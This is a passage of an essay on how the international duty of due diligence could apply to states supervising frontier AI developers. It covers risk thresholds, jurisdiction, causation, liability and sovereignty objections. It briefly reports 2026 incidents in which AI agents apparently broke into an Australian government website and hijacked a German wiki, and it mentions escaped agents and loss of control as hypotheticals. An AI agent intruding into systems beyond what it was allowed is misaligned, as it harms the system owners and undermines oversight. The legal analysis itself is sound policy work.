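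Even at a constant $10 million per death avoided, a state has to require more safeguards as the starting risk increases, because each safeguard avoids more deaths. British regulators also raise the multiplier with the risk, so they expect companies to spend more for each death avoided. Both approaches are compatible with the ICJ's statement that more probable and more serious harm demands more care, so that statement does not settle whether a state must require more spending per death avoided when the danger is greater.

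British regulators do not rely on the calculation alone. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its inspectors, describes the judgment as mainly qualitative. A company cannot use cost-benefit analysis to reject established good practice unless its alternative is at least as safe. If most frontier developers already used safeguard B, a cost of $50 million per death would be a weak reason for leaving it out. ONR also disregards whether a company can afford a precaution, whereas international law expects less of a state with limited means.

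British regulators combine this duty with numerical levels. According to ONR, a risk can be unacceptable even if the operator has reduced it as far as reasonably practicable, and broadly acceptable even if the operator has not shown this. The 1 in 1,000 release is an example of the first situation, and the cheap safeguard is an example of the second. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reports that many industries combine the two tests, with a ceiling above which a risk is unacceptable and a zone below it where companies must keep reducing the risk. A state that did this for AI would block the 1 in 1,000 release and require the $100,000 safeguard, but it would still need an agreed ceiling.

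A British risk threshold would be hard to apply to a model release. HSE proposed that a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death is broadly acceptable for a member of the public. Spread over eight billion people, the ten expected deaths in the fictional case come to about one in 800 million for each person, so the release would be negligible. If all the victims lived in one city of five million, the risk to each resident would be one in 500,000, which is above HSE's level. HSE therefore expects companies to consider the scale of a major accident as well as the risk to each person.

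A fixed risk limit is also easier to apply to radiation than to AI, because regulators can convert a tolerable chance of death into a dose that instruments can measure. Their standard model assumes that each sievert of radiation adds a 5 per cent chance of fatal cancer. An annual risk of death of one in a million therefore corresponds to 0.02 millisieverts a year, which ONR used as its benchmark for people outside a nuclear site. Nobody has a comparable way to convert the probability of an AI disaster into a test result.

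Even so, the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), by a government taskforce under the economist John Fingleton, objects that the benchmark is more than a hundred times lower than the dose an average person in Britain receives each year. Operators nevertheless treated it as a target. In one case a reactor's designers added expensive air filters that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. In July, ONR (2026) proposed raising the level to 0.1 millisieverts and telling inspectors not to seek further improvements below it. A duty to keep reducing risk can require more and more work for very little benefit unless somebody sets a level below which officials stop asking for reductions.

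The review also wanted to replace gross disproportion with a plain test of what is proportionate. The legal basis for the stricter wording is less firm than it seems. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, cites the 2011 case of *Quantum v Baker*, in which a judge of Britain's highest court called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. Nail's law firm had proposed much of the replacement wording to the taskforce. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised to define the term in legislation for the nuclear industry and to settle any changes before the end of the year. The choice of test would matter in the fictional case, where A costs $4 million per death avoided and Britain values avoiding a death at about $3 million. A company would clearly have to install A under gross disproportion, but could argue that it need not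 under a plain test of proportion.

### Ten careful releases

Suppose that, in the state that pays up to $10 million, ten companies each release a model with a starting risk of 1 in 10,000 and install A. A lowers each model's risk to 1 in 20,000 a year, and every release passes. If the risks are independent, though, the combined risk is about 1 in 2,000 a year, with 50 expected deaths a year. A single company could reach the same total in ten years by releasing one such model a year and never withdrawing any.

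A cap has the same weakness if it applies to each release separately, since ten releases at 1 in 100,000 add up to 1 in 10,000. A cap on the total would allow only one release with A and B, or two if both companies also adopted C. The government would then have to decide which companies could go ahead.

The British nuclear industry has a similar gap. Each operator has to reduce only the risks it controls, and the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* found that no one has a duty to reduce the total. It recommended giving one body oversight of all the risks in a programme. The UK government accepted this and gave the job to the Ministry of Defence for military programmes and the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority for the clean-up of civil sites.

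Adding the risks together is wrong if the models are interchangeable. When a criminal can use any of the ten equally well, one company's filters save almost nobody, because the criminal moves to another model. Each company could then correctly show that A costs far more than $10 million per death avoided, as long as the other nine had no filters. But if the ten models together create a risk of 1 in 1,000 and all ten companies install A, they avoid 50 expected deaths for a total of $200 million, or $4 million per death.

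International law has an advantage over the British rules here because the duty of prevention binds the state, not the individual company. A state that supervises all ten companies can therefore consider them together, make them all install filters at once, and look for safeguards they could share. If one customer-checking service could do B's work for all ten independent releases that have already installed A, for $200 million, it would avoid 40 expected deaths a year at $5 million each. A state with a $10 million limit would have to require that service, even though it could not require any single company to pay for B.

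The advantage shrinks when the companies are in different countries. If eight of the ten are in one state and two in another, and each state sets up its own service for $200 million, each death avoided costs $6.25 million in the first state and $25 million in the second. With a limit of $10 million per death avoided, only the state with eight companies would have to act, unless the two governments ran the service together.

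## Who decides that a state was not diligent, and what follows

If the state with eight companies refuses to set up the shared customer-checking service, a government whose citizens bear the risk can protest. It can take the dispute to an international court only if both states have consented. International Law Observer lists three ways of consenting to the ICJ: a standing declaration, a clause in a treaty, and an agreement to submit one particular dispute.

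### Who can take whom to court

A state's declaration accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice helps it only against a state that has made one too, as the Court's *Declarations recognizing the jurisdiction of the Court as compulsory* (2022) explains. The UN Treaty Collection lists Australia among the states with declarations, but Australia cannot use its declaration to sue the United States. The United States accepted the Court's jurisdiction in 1946 and withdrew its acceptance after Nicaragua sued it in 1984 over its support for the Contra rebels. China has no declaration either, since the government in Beijing rejected its predecessor's in 1972.

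European states differ on whether they accept jurisdiction. France, home of the developer Mistral, withdrew its acceptance in 1974 after Australia and New Zealand sued it over nuclear tests in the Pacific. Germany accepted in 2008, and most other EU members, including Ireland and the Netherlands, have also accepted. The European Commission supervises the most capable models, but the EU cannot be a party to a case because only states can. The United Kingdom accepts jurisdiction but excludes disputes with present or former Commonwealth members, so more than fifty countries, including Australia and Nigeria, cannot use its declaration to sue it.

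A state that has accepted the court's jurisdiction can also change its mind before anyone sues. Canada reserves the right to add exceptions that take effect the moment it notifies the UN, according to the Dutch government's treaty database.

Argentina could bring the pulp mills case because the 1975 river treaty let either country take disputes about the treaty to the ICJ. The clause covered only those disputes, so the Court would not consider Argentina's complaints about noise and visual pollution, which the treaty did not deal with. The Biological Weapons Convention, probably the most relevant treaty for AI misuse, has no such clause. A party can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes.

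The Trail case and the *Alabama* arbitration both depended on the third route, the first through the convention of 1935 and the second through a treaty that Britain and the United States signed in 1871. Britain, the largest naval power, had reason to agree because it did not want neutral shipyards to arm its enemies in the next war. The United States might one day have a similar reason to accept arbitration over AI, if it came to fear foreign models as much as other countries fear American ones.

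An affected state could instead sue a country that hosts the servers, provided that country accepts jurisdiction. In 1992 the ICJ let Nauru sue Australia alone over phosphate mining, although Britain and New Zealand had helped administer the island. But the Court will not decide a case if it must first rule on the responsibility of a state that is not a party. Nigeria could perhaps sue Ireland over Ireland's supervision of a data centre, but not over what American regulators should have done in California.

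### Carelessness before harm

If a court had jurisdiction, it would have to decide whether carelessness alone is a breach. In the Bosnian Genocide case, the ICJ held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. The Court relied on the Commission's articles on state responsibility, under which a state breaches a duty to prevent a given event when the event occurs. By that reasoning, a government could leave a dangerous laboratory unsupervised for years without breaking the law until an AI agent did serious damage abroad.

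By contrast, the climate opinion treats the lack of diligence itself as the wrongful act. A state has to prove that the breach caused damage only if it wants reparation. The seabed chamber had already said in 2011 that a state can be responsible under customary law without material damage, although it read the law of the sea convention as requiring damage before a sponsoring state is liable. In the Costa Rican road case, Judge Joan Donoghue wrote separately that a state can breach its duty of diligence even if its neighbour suffers no material damage.

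The later view suits the duty of prevention better. The Genocide Convention requires states to prevent a particular event, whereas Article 3 of the articles on prevention also requires them to minimise risk. A state that leaves a risk needlessly high has already failed to do that. The authorities do not all support this view, though. Nicaragua's pollution claim in the road case failed for lack of proven harm, and the judges who wrote the climate opinion had ample evidence of harm before them. On either view, a government that skips a required assessment is in breach at once.

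### Proving what carelessness caused

To receive compensation, the affected state must also show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and the damage. For a failure to regulate, that means showing that a proper rule would have changed the company's behaviour and so prevented the damage.

The ICJ found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, and Serbia could not escape responsibility by arguing that its efforts would have failed anyway. But the court awarded no compensation, because it could not conclude that the killers would have stopped if Serbia had done what it should.

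A model's unpredictability makes it harder in some cases than in others to prove that a state's lack of diligence caused the harm. If an agent breaks into a foreign system during a test, nobody may be able to explain why it chose that target, but running the test on a computer with no internet access would have prevented the break-in anyway. It is harder to prove that filters would have prevented biological misuse, because a determined criminal might have got past them or switched to another company's model. A court could well find that a government was careless in not requiring filters and still award no compensation.

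Marques argues that, when a state runs a cyber operation itself, an attacker's use of a well-documented technique cannot easily count as an unforeseeable event that breaks the chain of causation. Only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break it. The same reasoning would support a claim against a government that let a company release a model with a publicly known jailbreak.

Much of the evidence would be in the company's server logs. In a 2022 judgment on reparations, the ICJ made Uganda prove that its failures had *not* caused particular injuries in Ituri, a part of the Democratic Republic of the Congo that it had occupied. An affected state could ask the Court to shift the burden of proof in the same way, arguing that only the other state can get the evidence. The request would probably fail, because the Court shifted the burden to Uganda on account of the occupation.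 The affected state might do better by relying on circumstantial evidence, which the Court accepted from Britain in the Corfu Channel case.

Several states may have contributed to the damage. On emissions, the ICJ held that science can determine each state's share of the total, and that one wrongdoer can be held responsible even when there are others (paragraphs 429 to 431), as Tonmoy Halder describes in EJIL: Talk!'s *Apportioning Historical Responsibility After the ICJ’s Climate Advisory Opinion* (2026). Halder agrees with Federica Paddeu and Miles Jackson, two international lawyers, that the Court did not work out how to divide the compensation between states. AI makes the division harder because it has no common unit, like a tonne of carbon dioxide, for comparing the state that supervised the developer with the state that ignored the user. A court might decline to divide the compensation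 at all, as when Albania had to pay for all the damage to the British ships although someone else had laid the mines.

### When the danger is to everyone

Australia can complain about an intrusion into an Australian website because Australia is the injured state. If a laboratory is careless with a model that might start a pandemic anywhere, every country is at risk but none has yet been injured.

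The ICJ faced a similar difficulty with the climate and held that states owe their duties to protect it to all other states, which makes them duties *erga omnes* (paragraph 442). Any state may invoke such duties and demand that a breach stop, but an uninjured state can claim reparation only on behalf of injured ones. The same reasoning would fit a pandemic or a loss of control over AI, whose effects would not stop at borders, but not a break-in at one ministry. No court has extended this reasoning to AI.

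Recognising the no-harm rule as *erga omnes*, or owed to all states, would not by itself let a state sue over a breach. In a 1995 case about East Timor, the ICJ held that the *erga omnes* character of a rule does not remove the need for consent to jurisdiction. Tuvalu might therefore be entitled to complain about American supervision of AI but have no court that could hear the complaint.

### What the careless state owes

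The state must end the breach if it is continuing and, where circumstances require, offer assurances that it will not happen again. For AI, that might mean giving a regulator power over internal tests, but a court would probably leave the choice of means to the government. The state must also make full reparation by restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation, or giving satisfaction, such as an apology. A court's declaration that the state broke the law can be sufficient satisfaction, as it was for Argentina and Nicaragua.

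Compensation can be small and slow to arrive. Costa Rica asked Nicaragua for about $6.7 million for the damage to the wetland and in 2018 received about $379,000. In 1949 the ICJ ordered Albania to pay Britain £843,947, and the two governments settled the debt only in the 1990s. If a state refuses to comply, the other state can turn to the Security Council. Nicaragua did so in 1986 after winning its case against the United States, which vetoed the resolution.

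An injured state may also take countermeasures, breaking one of its own obligations towards the wrongdoing state to make that state comply. It must first call on the other state to meet its obligations and offer to negotiate, unless it needs urgent measures to preserve its rights. Countermeasures must be proportionate and reversible as far as possible, and they must not involve force. For example, if Australia concluded that lax American supervision had breached the duty of prevention, it could suspend a commitment to American AI firms under the two countries' trade agreement until the United States acted.

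Australia would take countermeasures at its own risk. If a tribunal later found that the United States had been diligent, Australia would itself be in breach. That mistake is easier to make because the standard has no number in it, so countermeasures are safest where the omission is plain, as when a government never answered a request for information. Many useful responses do not need to be justified as countermeasures. For example, a ministry can normally stop buying a company's models whether or not anyone has broken international law.

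### What governments did in 2026

No government appears to have invoked another state's responsibility over the AI incidents of 2026. Van Benthem wrote on EJIL: Talk! in October that the incidents had so far been between companies, or between companies and governments.

Australia had the strongest reason to complain. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had been slow to tell his government about the breach. *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed it on 10 September in an email to a department's generic address. Albanese announced an inquiry that would consider criminal charges against the company, and *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says* (Combs, 2026) reports that he promised legal consequences. OpenAI apologised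 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

China's security ministry commented on the German wiki, but *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (Global Times, 2026) reports only a safety warning.

Alliance politics explains some of Australia's restraint. Cory Alpert, who served in the Biden White House, writes in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that America's standing as a trusted ally will shape the response, and that nobody suggests Washington ordered the intrusion. Australia's legal case was also weak, because the agent reached aggregate health statistics but no personal information, and that is unlikely to count as significant harm.

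The United States could also say that it did not yet have reason to expect such an intrusion, which came before the run of company disclosures that began in late July. Albanese dated the intrusion to 18 July and OpenAI dates it to June. Australia would do better to ask about the weeks after the intrusion. If American officials learned of it before 10 September and passed nothing on, their silence would be easier to criticise than their failure to prevent the intrusion.

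Governments' silence does not prove that they reject the duty. No state brought a claim against the Soviet Union over Chernobyl's fallout either, partly because several of the affected countries had reactors of their own and did not want to set a precedent. But a year of complaints only to companies is not evidence that the duty covers AI.

### An advisory opinion on AI

The General Assembly can ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on any legal question, and no state can veto the request. It could ask what international law requires of states to prevent AI developed on their territory from harming others. The Court would be less likely to refuse a general question like this than one about a particular hack, since it may decline to answer if its opinion would in effect decide a dispute between two states without their consent.

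Vanuatu announced its campaign for an advisory opinion on climate change in September 2021, and the International Court of Justice delivered the opinion in July 2025. On that timetable, a campaign that started now would produce an opinion in late 2030, and AI models would be very different by then.

An opinion could settle whether the duty extends beyond the environment, which a single lawsuit is unlikely to do, but it could also go against those who asked for it. The Assembly's request about nuclear weapons passed by 78 votes to 43 in 1994, with most of the nuclear powers opposed. The judges then split seven to seven on the central question, and the president's casting vote produced an answer that left open whether a state could use the weapons when its survival was at stake. A divided opinion on AI would give the United States a stronger argument than it has now. Supporters would be wise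 to gather more national statements accepting the duty before asking.

A specialised UN agency may ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion only on matters within its own work. The ICJ refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about nuclear weapons in 1996 for this reason, so a request about AI in general would be better coming from the UN General Assembly.

### Courts at home, and liability without fault

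A victim can sue the company instead of the state. National courts can compel evidence and seize assets, which the ICJ cannot, and the claimant does not need a government's support. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) calls responsibility for autonomous attacks an untested question and reports that Hugging Face did not plan to sue for now.

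Foreign victims face extra obstacles. After the Bhopal disaster, a federal judge in New York sent the Indian victims' claims against Union Carbide back to India, where the company settled for $470 million. Foreigners also cannot easily sue the American government for poor supervision, because the statute that allows negligence claims against it excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. Article 15 of the articles on prevention would forbid a state to discriminate by nationality, residence or place of injury in giving access to its courts, though this may go further than customary law.

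Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps remain in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, wants the law changed so that companies are liable for what their systems do. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, thinks American law already has a suitable tool in its rule for ultrahazardous activities such as blasting. That rule imposes strict liability, which means a company pays for the damage however careful it was, and the victim does not have to prove what a reasonable developer would have done.

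Several treaties do the same across borders. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, the launching state itself must pay for damage its space objects cause on the ground, without proof of fault. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. The nuclear treaties make the plant's operator strictly liable, generally cap that liability, require insurance, and send most claims to the courts of one country. The International Law Commission's non-binding 2006 principles on allocating loss recommend that operators be liable for hazardous activities in general without proof of fault.

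Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, examines these models for AI and finds strict liability and pooled compensation funds the most promising features to borrow. Tran does not propose a treaty, because states in an arms race are unlikely to sign one. Tran also asks why taxpayers should underwrite a private technology whose public benefit is less clear than a vaccine's.

Strict liability would complement the duty of diligence well for moderate harms. In the fictional case of the previous section, a company that had to pay $10 million for each death would owe $1 trillion if the epidemic happened, or $100 million a year on average. Safeguard A halves that average for $20 million, so the company would install it without being told to. But a company worth $50 billion cannot pay more than that, so its average loss is only $5 million a year. Safeguard A would then save it $2.5 million,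 which is less than A costs, and the company would not install it. Compulsory insurance would help, though no insurer is likely to cover a trillion dollars. For the worst harms, somebody still has to make the company take the precaution in advance, and under the no-harm rule that is the state's job.

### Without a judge

Most disputes about diligence would never reach a court, but the duty can still influence them. If a government cites the duty when asking another state for an impact assessment or an incident report, that state needs to give a legal explanation for refusing, whereas it could ignore a request for a favour.

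A state's own institutions can also apply the duty. Germany's constitution makes the general rules of international law part of federal law and ranks them above ordinary statutes, so a German court could in principle consider whether Germany had been diligent. In the *Urgenda* case of 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court drew on the no-harm rule when it upheld an order that the Netherlands cut its emissions faster. American courts are much less likely to apply the rule in this way, and American legislators would have to be persuaded on other grounds.

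Article 19 of the articles on prevention also lets either state call for a fact-finding commission if the two cannot agree within six months on how to settle their dispute. The commission would have one member from each side and a chair from a third country. The article is probably not customary law, so the United States could decline. If it accepted, the commission would report its findings and recommendations, which both governments would have to consider in good faith but would not have to follow.

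## Whether a standard of conduct answers the sovereignty objections

A government that declines a fact-finding commission will probably say that its supervision of AI companies is its own business. Governments resist a fixed level of AI risk for much the same reason, and also object on grounds of consent, inspection and the equal treatment of rich and poor countries. Supporters of due diligence think a standard of conduct avoids these objections, but sceptics think they return as soon as somebody has to judge whether a state was careful enough.

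### A duty that comes with territory

Supporters can argue that the duty is part of sovereignty. They can cite the 1928 Island of Palmas award, in which the arbitrator Max Huber wrote that a state's exclusive right to act within its territory comes with a duty to protect the rights of other states there. The United States claimed the island through Spain, which had supposedly discovered it, while the Netherlands claimed to have exercised sovereignty there since at least 1677. Huber awarded the island to the Netherlands.

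To explain why governing an island counts for more than discovering it, Huber reasoned in the award (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 1928) that a state's exclusive right to act on its territory "has as corollary a duty" to protect the rights of other states there. A state cannot perform this duty in a place it does not govern, so sovereignty has to mean more than the right to keep other states out.

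Kenya cannot send inspectors to an AI laboratory in California, because only American authorities have power there. On Huber's reasoning, this is why the United States owes Kenya some protection. A government that claimed exclusive authority over its AI companies but denied any responsibility for the harm they do abroad would be accepting the rights of sovereignty without its duties.

Still, Huber's award is weaker support than its fame suggests. Neither country had complained of cross-border harm, and Huber wrote about protecting foreign rights "within the territory", including those of foreigners who live there. The Trail arbitration later applied a similar idea to harm that crosses a border. Oyarzábal told the International Law Commission in July 2026 that it still had to decide whether diligence is mainly a matter of territory and relations between neighbours or a broader question of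 how states should behave. A diligence rule that covers models able to do harm in any country would require the broader version, which is less settled.

Supporters have other arguments that do not depend on Huber. If the duty is customary law, it binds the United States and China even if neither ratifies a treaty. It also lets each country choose how to comply. The United States could license frontier developers, require them to insure, or make the current voluntary tests compulsory. China could extend the security assessment it already requires for public AI services to cover harm abroad. The duty would be less demanding for a country with few experts.

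### The decision that remains

Sceptics can point out that the affected state is sovereign too. In *The Politics of International Law* (1990), the Finnish jurist Martti Koskenniemi imagined noxious fumes drifting from state A into state B. A relies on its sovereign right to use its own resources, and B relies on its right to be free from harm. Each can present its own claim as sovereignty and the other's as selfishness. A judge cannot choose between them using the concept of sovereignty, so the judge has to balance the two interests, and the no-harm rule does not specify how much weight each deserves.

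Koskenniemi concluded that international law mostly defers hard decisions to further procedure, interpretation or equity, and he applied this argument to environmental disputes in a 1991 article. When governments cannot agree on how much pollution is acceptable, they write that it must be "appropriate" or "equitable", which leaves the choice to whoever later applies those words. Due diligence for AI defers the decision in the same way. Australia and the United States would both accept that a developer should take reasonable care, but they could still disagree completely about whether testing an agent with live internet access was reasonable.

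The courts have also denied that the state of origin is the final judge of its own diligence, since they assess diligence objectively. Under paragraph 137 of the climate opinion (United Nations text), what diligence requires normally depends on the circumstances of the particular state, but a court may also identify a general standard if the character of the risk calls for one. The ICJ did this when it called the climate standard "stringent", a word governments had not negotiated. A government concerned about its sovereignty might reasonably prefer a numerical limit on risk, which it could read before deciding whether to sign.

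A state that has consented to a general duty may still reject an outside judgment on how it performed that duty, as China did in 2016. In a case brought by the Philippines, a tribunal under the law of the sea convention found that China had failed in its duty to protect the marine environment. China had known that Chinese boats were taking giant clams and other endangered species from reefs in the South China Sea, and it had tolerated and even protected the boats. Although China had voluntarily joined the convention years earlier, it refused to take part in the case and declared the award null and void.

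Koskenniemi's argument is weaker when the state has done nothing. Judges could see that Costa Rica had never assessed its road's environmental impact without balancing its interests against Nicaragua's. There is similarly little to balance when a government ignores a warning about an escaped AI agent or never asks a developer for its test results. The deferred dispute is therefore narrower than the original one and mostly concerns governments that have taken some care and claim it was enough. These are likely to include the governments of the leading AI countries.

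### The vote of 20 May 2026

The UN General Assembly's response to the climate opinion is the best evidence of how governments react to a strict standard of conduct. Vanuatu and allied states asked the Assembly to welcome the opinion, and according to IISD, the resolution passed on 20 May 2026 by 141 votes to eight, with 28 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against. In the text published by the United Nations, the Assembly called on states to comply with their climate obligations "as identified by the Court", which include stringent due diligence according to each state's capabilities.

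Explaining her vote, the American delegate objected that the resolution treated an advisory opinion, which does not rest on states' consent, as a source of binding obligations (UN Transcripts, *General Assembly*, 2026). She also said that the Court was legally wrong to find a duty to prevent significant harm to the global climate as a whole. She said such a rule would "impermissibly interfere with each state's sovereign rights" to manage its own energy policy. IISD summarises this as a charge of overreach into sovereignty.

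The customary duty she attacked is a duty of care. It gives no country an emissions quota and lets each choose its own policies, but the United States still considered it an intrusion. This is strong evidence that a standard of conduct does not avoid the sovereignty objections altogether.

Other governments had related complaints. India abstained, partly because it feared "judicial or quasi-judicial scrutiny" of national climate plans. Russia said climate obligations could not be universal without the express consent of all states. When the debate resumed on 4 June, Israel said the call to comply might infringe states' sovereignty and policy discretion (UN Transcripts, *General Assembly*, 2026, second record).

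Supporters replied that the resolution rested on existing law. Vanuatu told the Assembly that the Court had only clarified that law, and that protecting the climate was a legal obligation, not a matter of political discretion. It added that the resolution did not decide any dispute or hold any state responsible. Switzerland took a middle position on 4 June, saying that states have some discretion in setting their climate plans but that the obligation of due diligence limits it. These replies answer the objection about consent fairly well but the one about outside control less well, because Switzerland confirmed that someone other than the government may decide where its discretion ends.

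Perhaps the most revealing vote was on Saudi Arabia's proposal to delete the words "as identified by the court" and to ask states only to take the Court's views into account "as appropriate". Each government could then have decided how much of the Court's reading to accept. Mexico objected that "as appropriate" would dilute the obligations. The proposal lost by 97 votes to 34, with 26 abstentions, so most of the states that voted refused to leave the standard to each government's own judgment.

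However, the 141 states that voted in favour were less united than the number suggests. According to UN Transcripts, the United Kingdom had reservations about applying customary law to the climate, and Canada maintained that customary law on climate change had not fully developed. Australia said that its vote did not mean it agreed with every part of the opinion, and Timor-Leste denied that its vote expressed any acceptance of new customary rules. The vote therefore does not prove that 141 states accept the duty in detail.

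Supporters also removed some of the proposed enforcement. ICLRC's *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 80/263*, a commentary from a Russian legal research centre, reports that earlier drafts proposed an international register of climate damage and a possible new mechanism for reparation claims. Both were dropped, apparently because European states would not have supported them. Governments found it easier to endorse a duty of care than a way to claim reparations for breaching it, and there is no reason to expect them to act differently on AI.

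### What Washington and Beijing have said about AI

The American position on AI is blunter than its position on climate. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. He did not discuss whether the United States has a duty to stop its own developers from harming foreigners, and a government could consistently accept that duty while opposing a world regulator.

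China wants an international body but stresses sovereignty just as much. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government supported discussions within the UN on an institution to govern AI, and in July 2025 it proposed a world AI co-operation organisation. The 2023 document also commits countries to respecting one another's sovereignty and laws when they provide AI products abroad, and opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' affairs. These commitments come close to recognising that a state of origin has responsibilities to affected states. But they mainly concern what states and suppliers should refrain from doing, and do not by themselves establish that Beijing must supervise a Chinese company that publishes a dangerous model.

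Due diligence fits the American and Chinese positions better than a global cap on AI risk would. It does not need the central authority that the United States rejects, and it starts from the respect for sovereignty that China demands. Neither government has accepted it for AI, though, and it may stop suiting them once another state accuses one of them of a breach.

### Consent

The consent objection largely disappears if the no-harm rule is a general rule that already covers AI. A state then does not need to consent again for AI, just as it does not for each new kind of factory. If the rule covers only particular fields, the objection applies in full, because somebody has to show that states accept the rule for AI. Even a state bound by the rule must consent separately before an international court can judge it.

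A state can also try to avoid being bound by a customary rule as a persistent objector, by opposing the rule while it is forming. In the International Law Commission's formulation, the state must express its objection clearly and make it known to other states, and the exemption lasts only as long as the state persistently maintains the objection. The usual example is Norway, which had always opposed a supposed ten-mile limit on the width of bays. In 1951 the ICJ refused to apply the limit to the Norwegian coast for that reason, though it also doubted that the limit was a general rule at all.

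The United States has some support for such a claim, since it denied in 2021 that due diligence was a general obligation in cyberspace. Its other statements support the claim less. Kratsios rejected international governance, which is not clearly an objection to a duty of care, and the American speech in May 2026 concerned harm to the climate as a whole. Paragraphs 132 and 133 of the United Nations text record that participants in the climate proceedings generally accepted a duty to prevent significant environmental harm. Those who denied that it applied to the climate argued that it covers only direct cross-border harm, and that climate change is cumulative and global. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital network in another country does direct cross-border harm, so their argument would not exclude that case from the duty, though it could still matter for a pandemic or a worldwide loss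 of control.

Persistent objection would also have a disadvantage for the United States, because a state that denies a rule has difficulty relying on it against others. American presidents have relied on something very like the no-harm rule. In July 2021 Joe Biden said he had told Vladimir Putin that he expected Russia to act against ransomware gangs on its soil even though the Russian state did not sponsor them. A president who feared that a Chinese open model would help terrorists might want to make the same demand of Beijing.

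A successful objection would exempt only the objector. Speaking for small island states in the Assembly, Belize made this point about a different rule, on maritime boundaries and rising seas. It said that some governments might contest the rule and that the doctrine of persistent objection exists for them, but that their disagreement does not negate the rule. If the United States objected to a duty covering AI, Britain, France and the countries that host foreign data centres would still be bound by it. But the exemption would remove most of the leading developers from the duty's reach, so it matters much more for AI than for a rule that applies to 150 coastlines.

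### Control of domestic policy

A duty of care weakens the objection about outside control but does not remove it. The duty lets a government weigh the cost of each safeguard, as in the fictional case of the epidemic model, where a cap would have forbidden the most dangerous release. The government also acts first, and another state that complains has to prove that the care was inadequate.

The control may also tighten over time without the government's agreement. A numerical limit in a treaty normally stays the same until the parties change it, whereas the required care rises with new science and technology. If a Korean company invented a much better way to contain agents, American regulators might have to require something similar. Supporters can reply that any government with a duty of care should do this, but it is still a form of outside influence.

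How much outside influence a standard of conduct allows depends on who judges whether states have met it. The General Assembly asked the UN Secretary-General for a report on ways to advance compliance with states' climate obligations, "without implying any determination of responsibility". The United States opposed even this, saying the mandate had no basis and that it knew of no similar precedent. A yearly UN report on how countries supervise their AI developers would probably meet the same opposition.

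### Inequality

Governments object that a common rule burdens poor countries most. Iran objected, in the 4 June record in UN Transcripts, that the climate resolution requires states to use all means of preventing harm without considering whether developing countries can obtain or afford them. Ethiopia worried about new burdens on countries that had contributed almost nothing to the problem.

A standard of conduct handles this complaint better than a fixed number. In paragraph 150 of the climate opinion, the ICJ placed states on a spectrum, from rich countries that have emitted a great deal to the least developed, which have emitted little and have little capacity to change. In between are countries that have developed considerably since 1992, some of which now emit a great deal. This placement is itself disputed. The American delegate said that countries in the middle should not have "a free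 pass", while Brazil insisted on differences based partly on historical emissions. Oyarzábal wants capacity to count in judging diligence but warns against making the standard entirely relative.

These arguments should arise less often over AI than over emissions. Emissions have a long history, so a country can be responsible for much of the past damage but little of the present damage. The states that create most of the risk from frontier AI are creating it now, and they have the engineers and money to reduce it. China often calls itself a developing country, but a government whose companies train some of the world's best models could hardly claim the lighter duty of a country with no AI industry.

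A global cap on total risk might treat states unequally, because the first companies to release powerful models could use up the whole allowance and leave none for countries that develop their own later. China's 2023 initiative calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI. A duty of care sets no total to use up, so a latecomer can release a model if it takes the care that the danger and its own capabilities require.

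The other complaint is that powerful states would escape outside judgment. Outsiders would apply the standard to weak and middle-sized states that accept their judgment, such as Ireland, while the main states of origin would apply it to themselves. Due diligence does not remove this inequality in enforcement, and a fixed level of risk would not either unless the powerful states also accepted somebody to enforce it.

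Poorer states want help as well as lighter duties. In May 2026 Algeria introduced an amendment, for itself and 12 other states, to add the Paris Agreement's provisions on finance to the resolution. The Assembly rejected it, together with an amendment about energy, in a single vote of 91 to 53. A duty of diligence for AI would invite the same resentment if it required a poor country to supervise a foreign data centre without providing testers or training.

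### Inspection

A fixed risk level needs inspectors, since nobody can otherwise check that a developer is below it, but the customary duty of due diligence gives foreign governments no right to inspect. The Corfu Channel judgment is direct authority for this. The ICJ held that Britain violated Albania's sovereignty when its navy swept Albanian waters for mines without permission, and rejected Britain's argument that it had needed to secure the evidence. By the same reasoning, Australia could not break into an American company's servers to find out how an AI agent had escaped.

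A state can sometimes also keep its secrets in court. In the Corfu Channel case, the Court asked Britain for the naval orders behind the October voyage. Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy, and the Court drew no adverse conclusion from the refusal. The United States could try the same argument if a court asked for the results of a classified test of a model.

A standard of conduct avoids the sovereignty objection at the outset but creates a problem of proof. The problem is small if an affected state complains that a government had no law on dangerous tests, because statutes are public. It is also manageable if the dispute is about whether an assessment came before a release, since a dated document can show this without revealing anything about the model's design. But if the government says its experts tested the safeguards and found them adequate, an affected state cannot contest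 this without seeing something of the tests. Either the government must then disclose information or the affected state must accept its word, which is the choice that inspection was supposed to settle.

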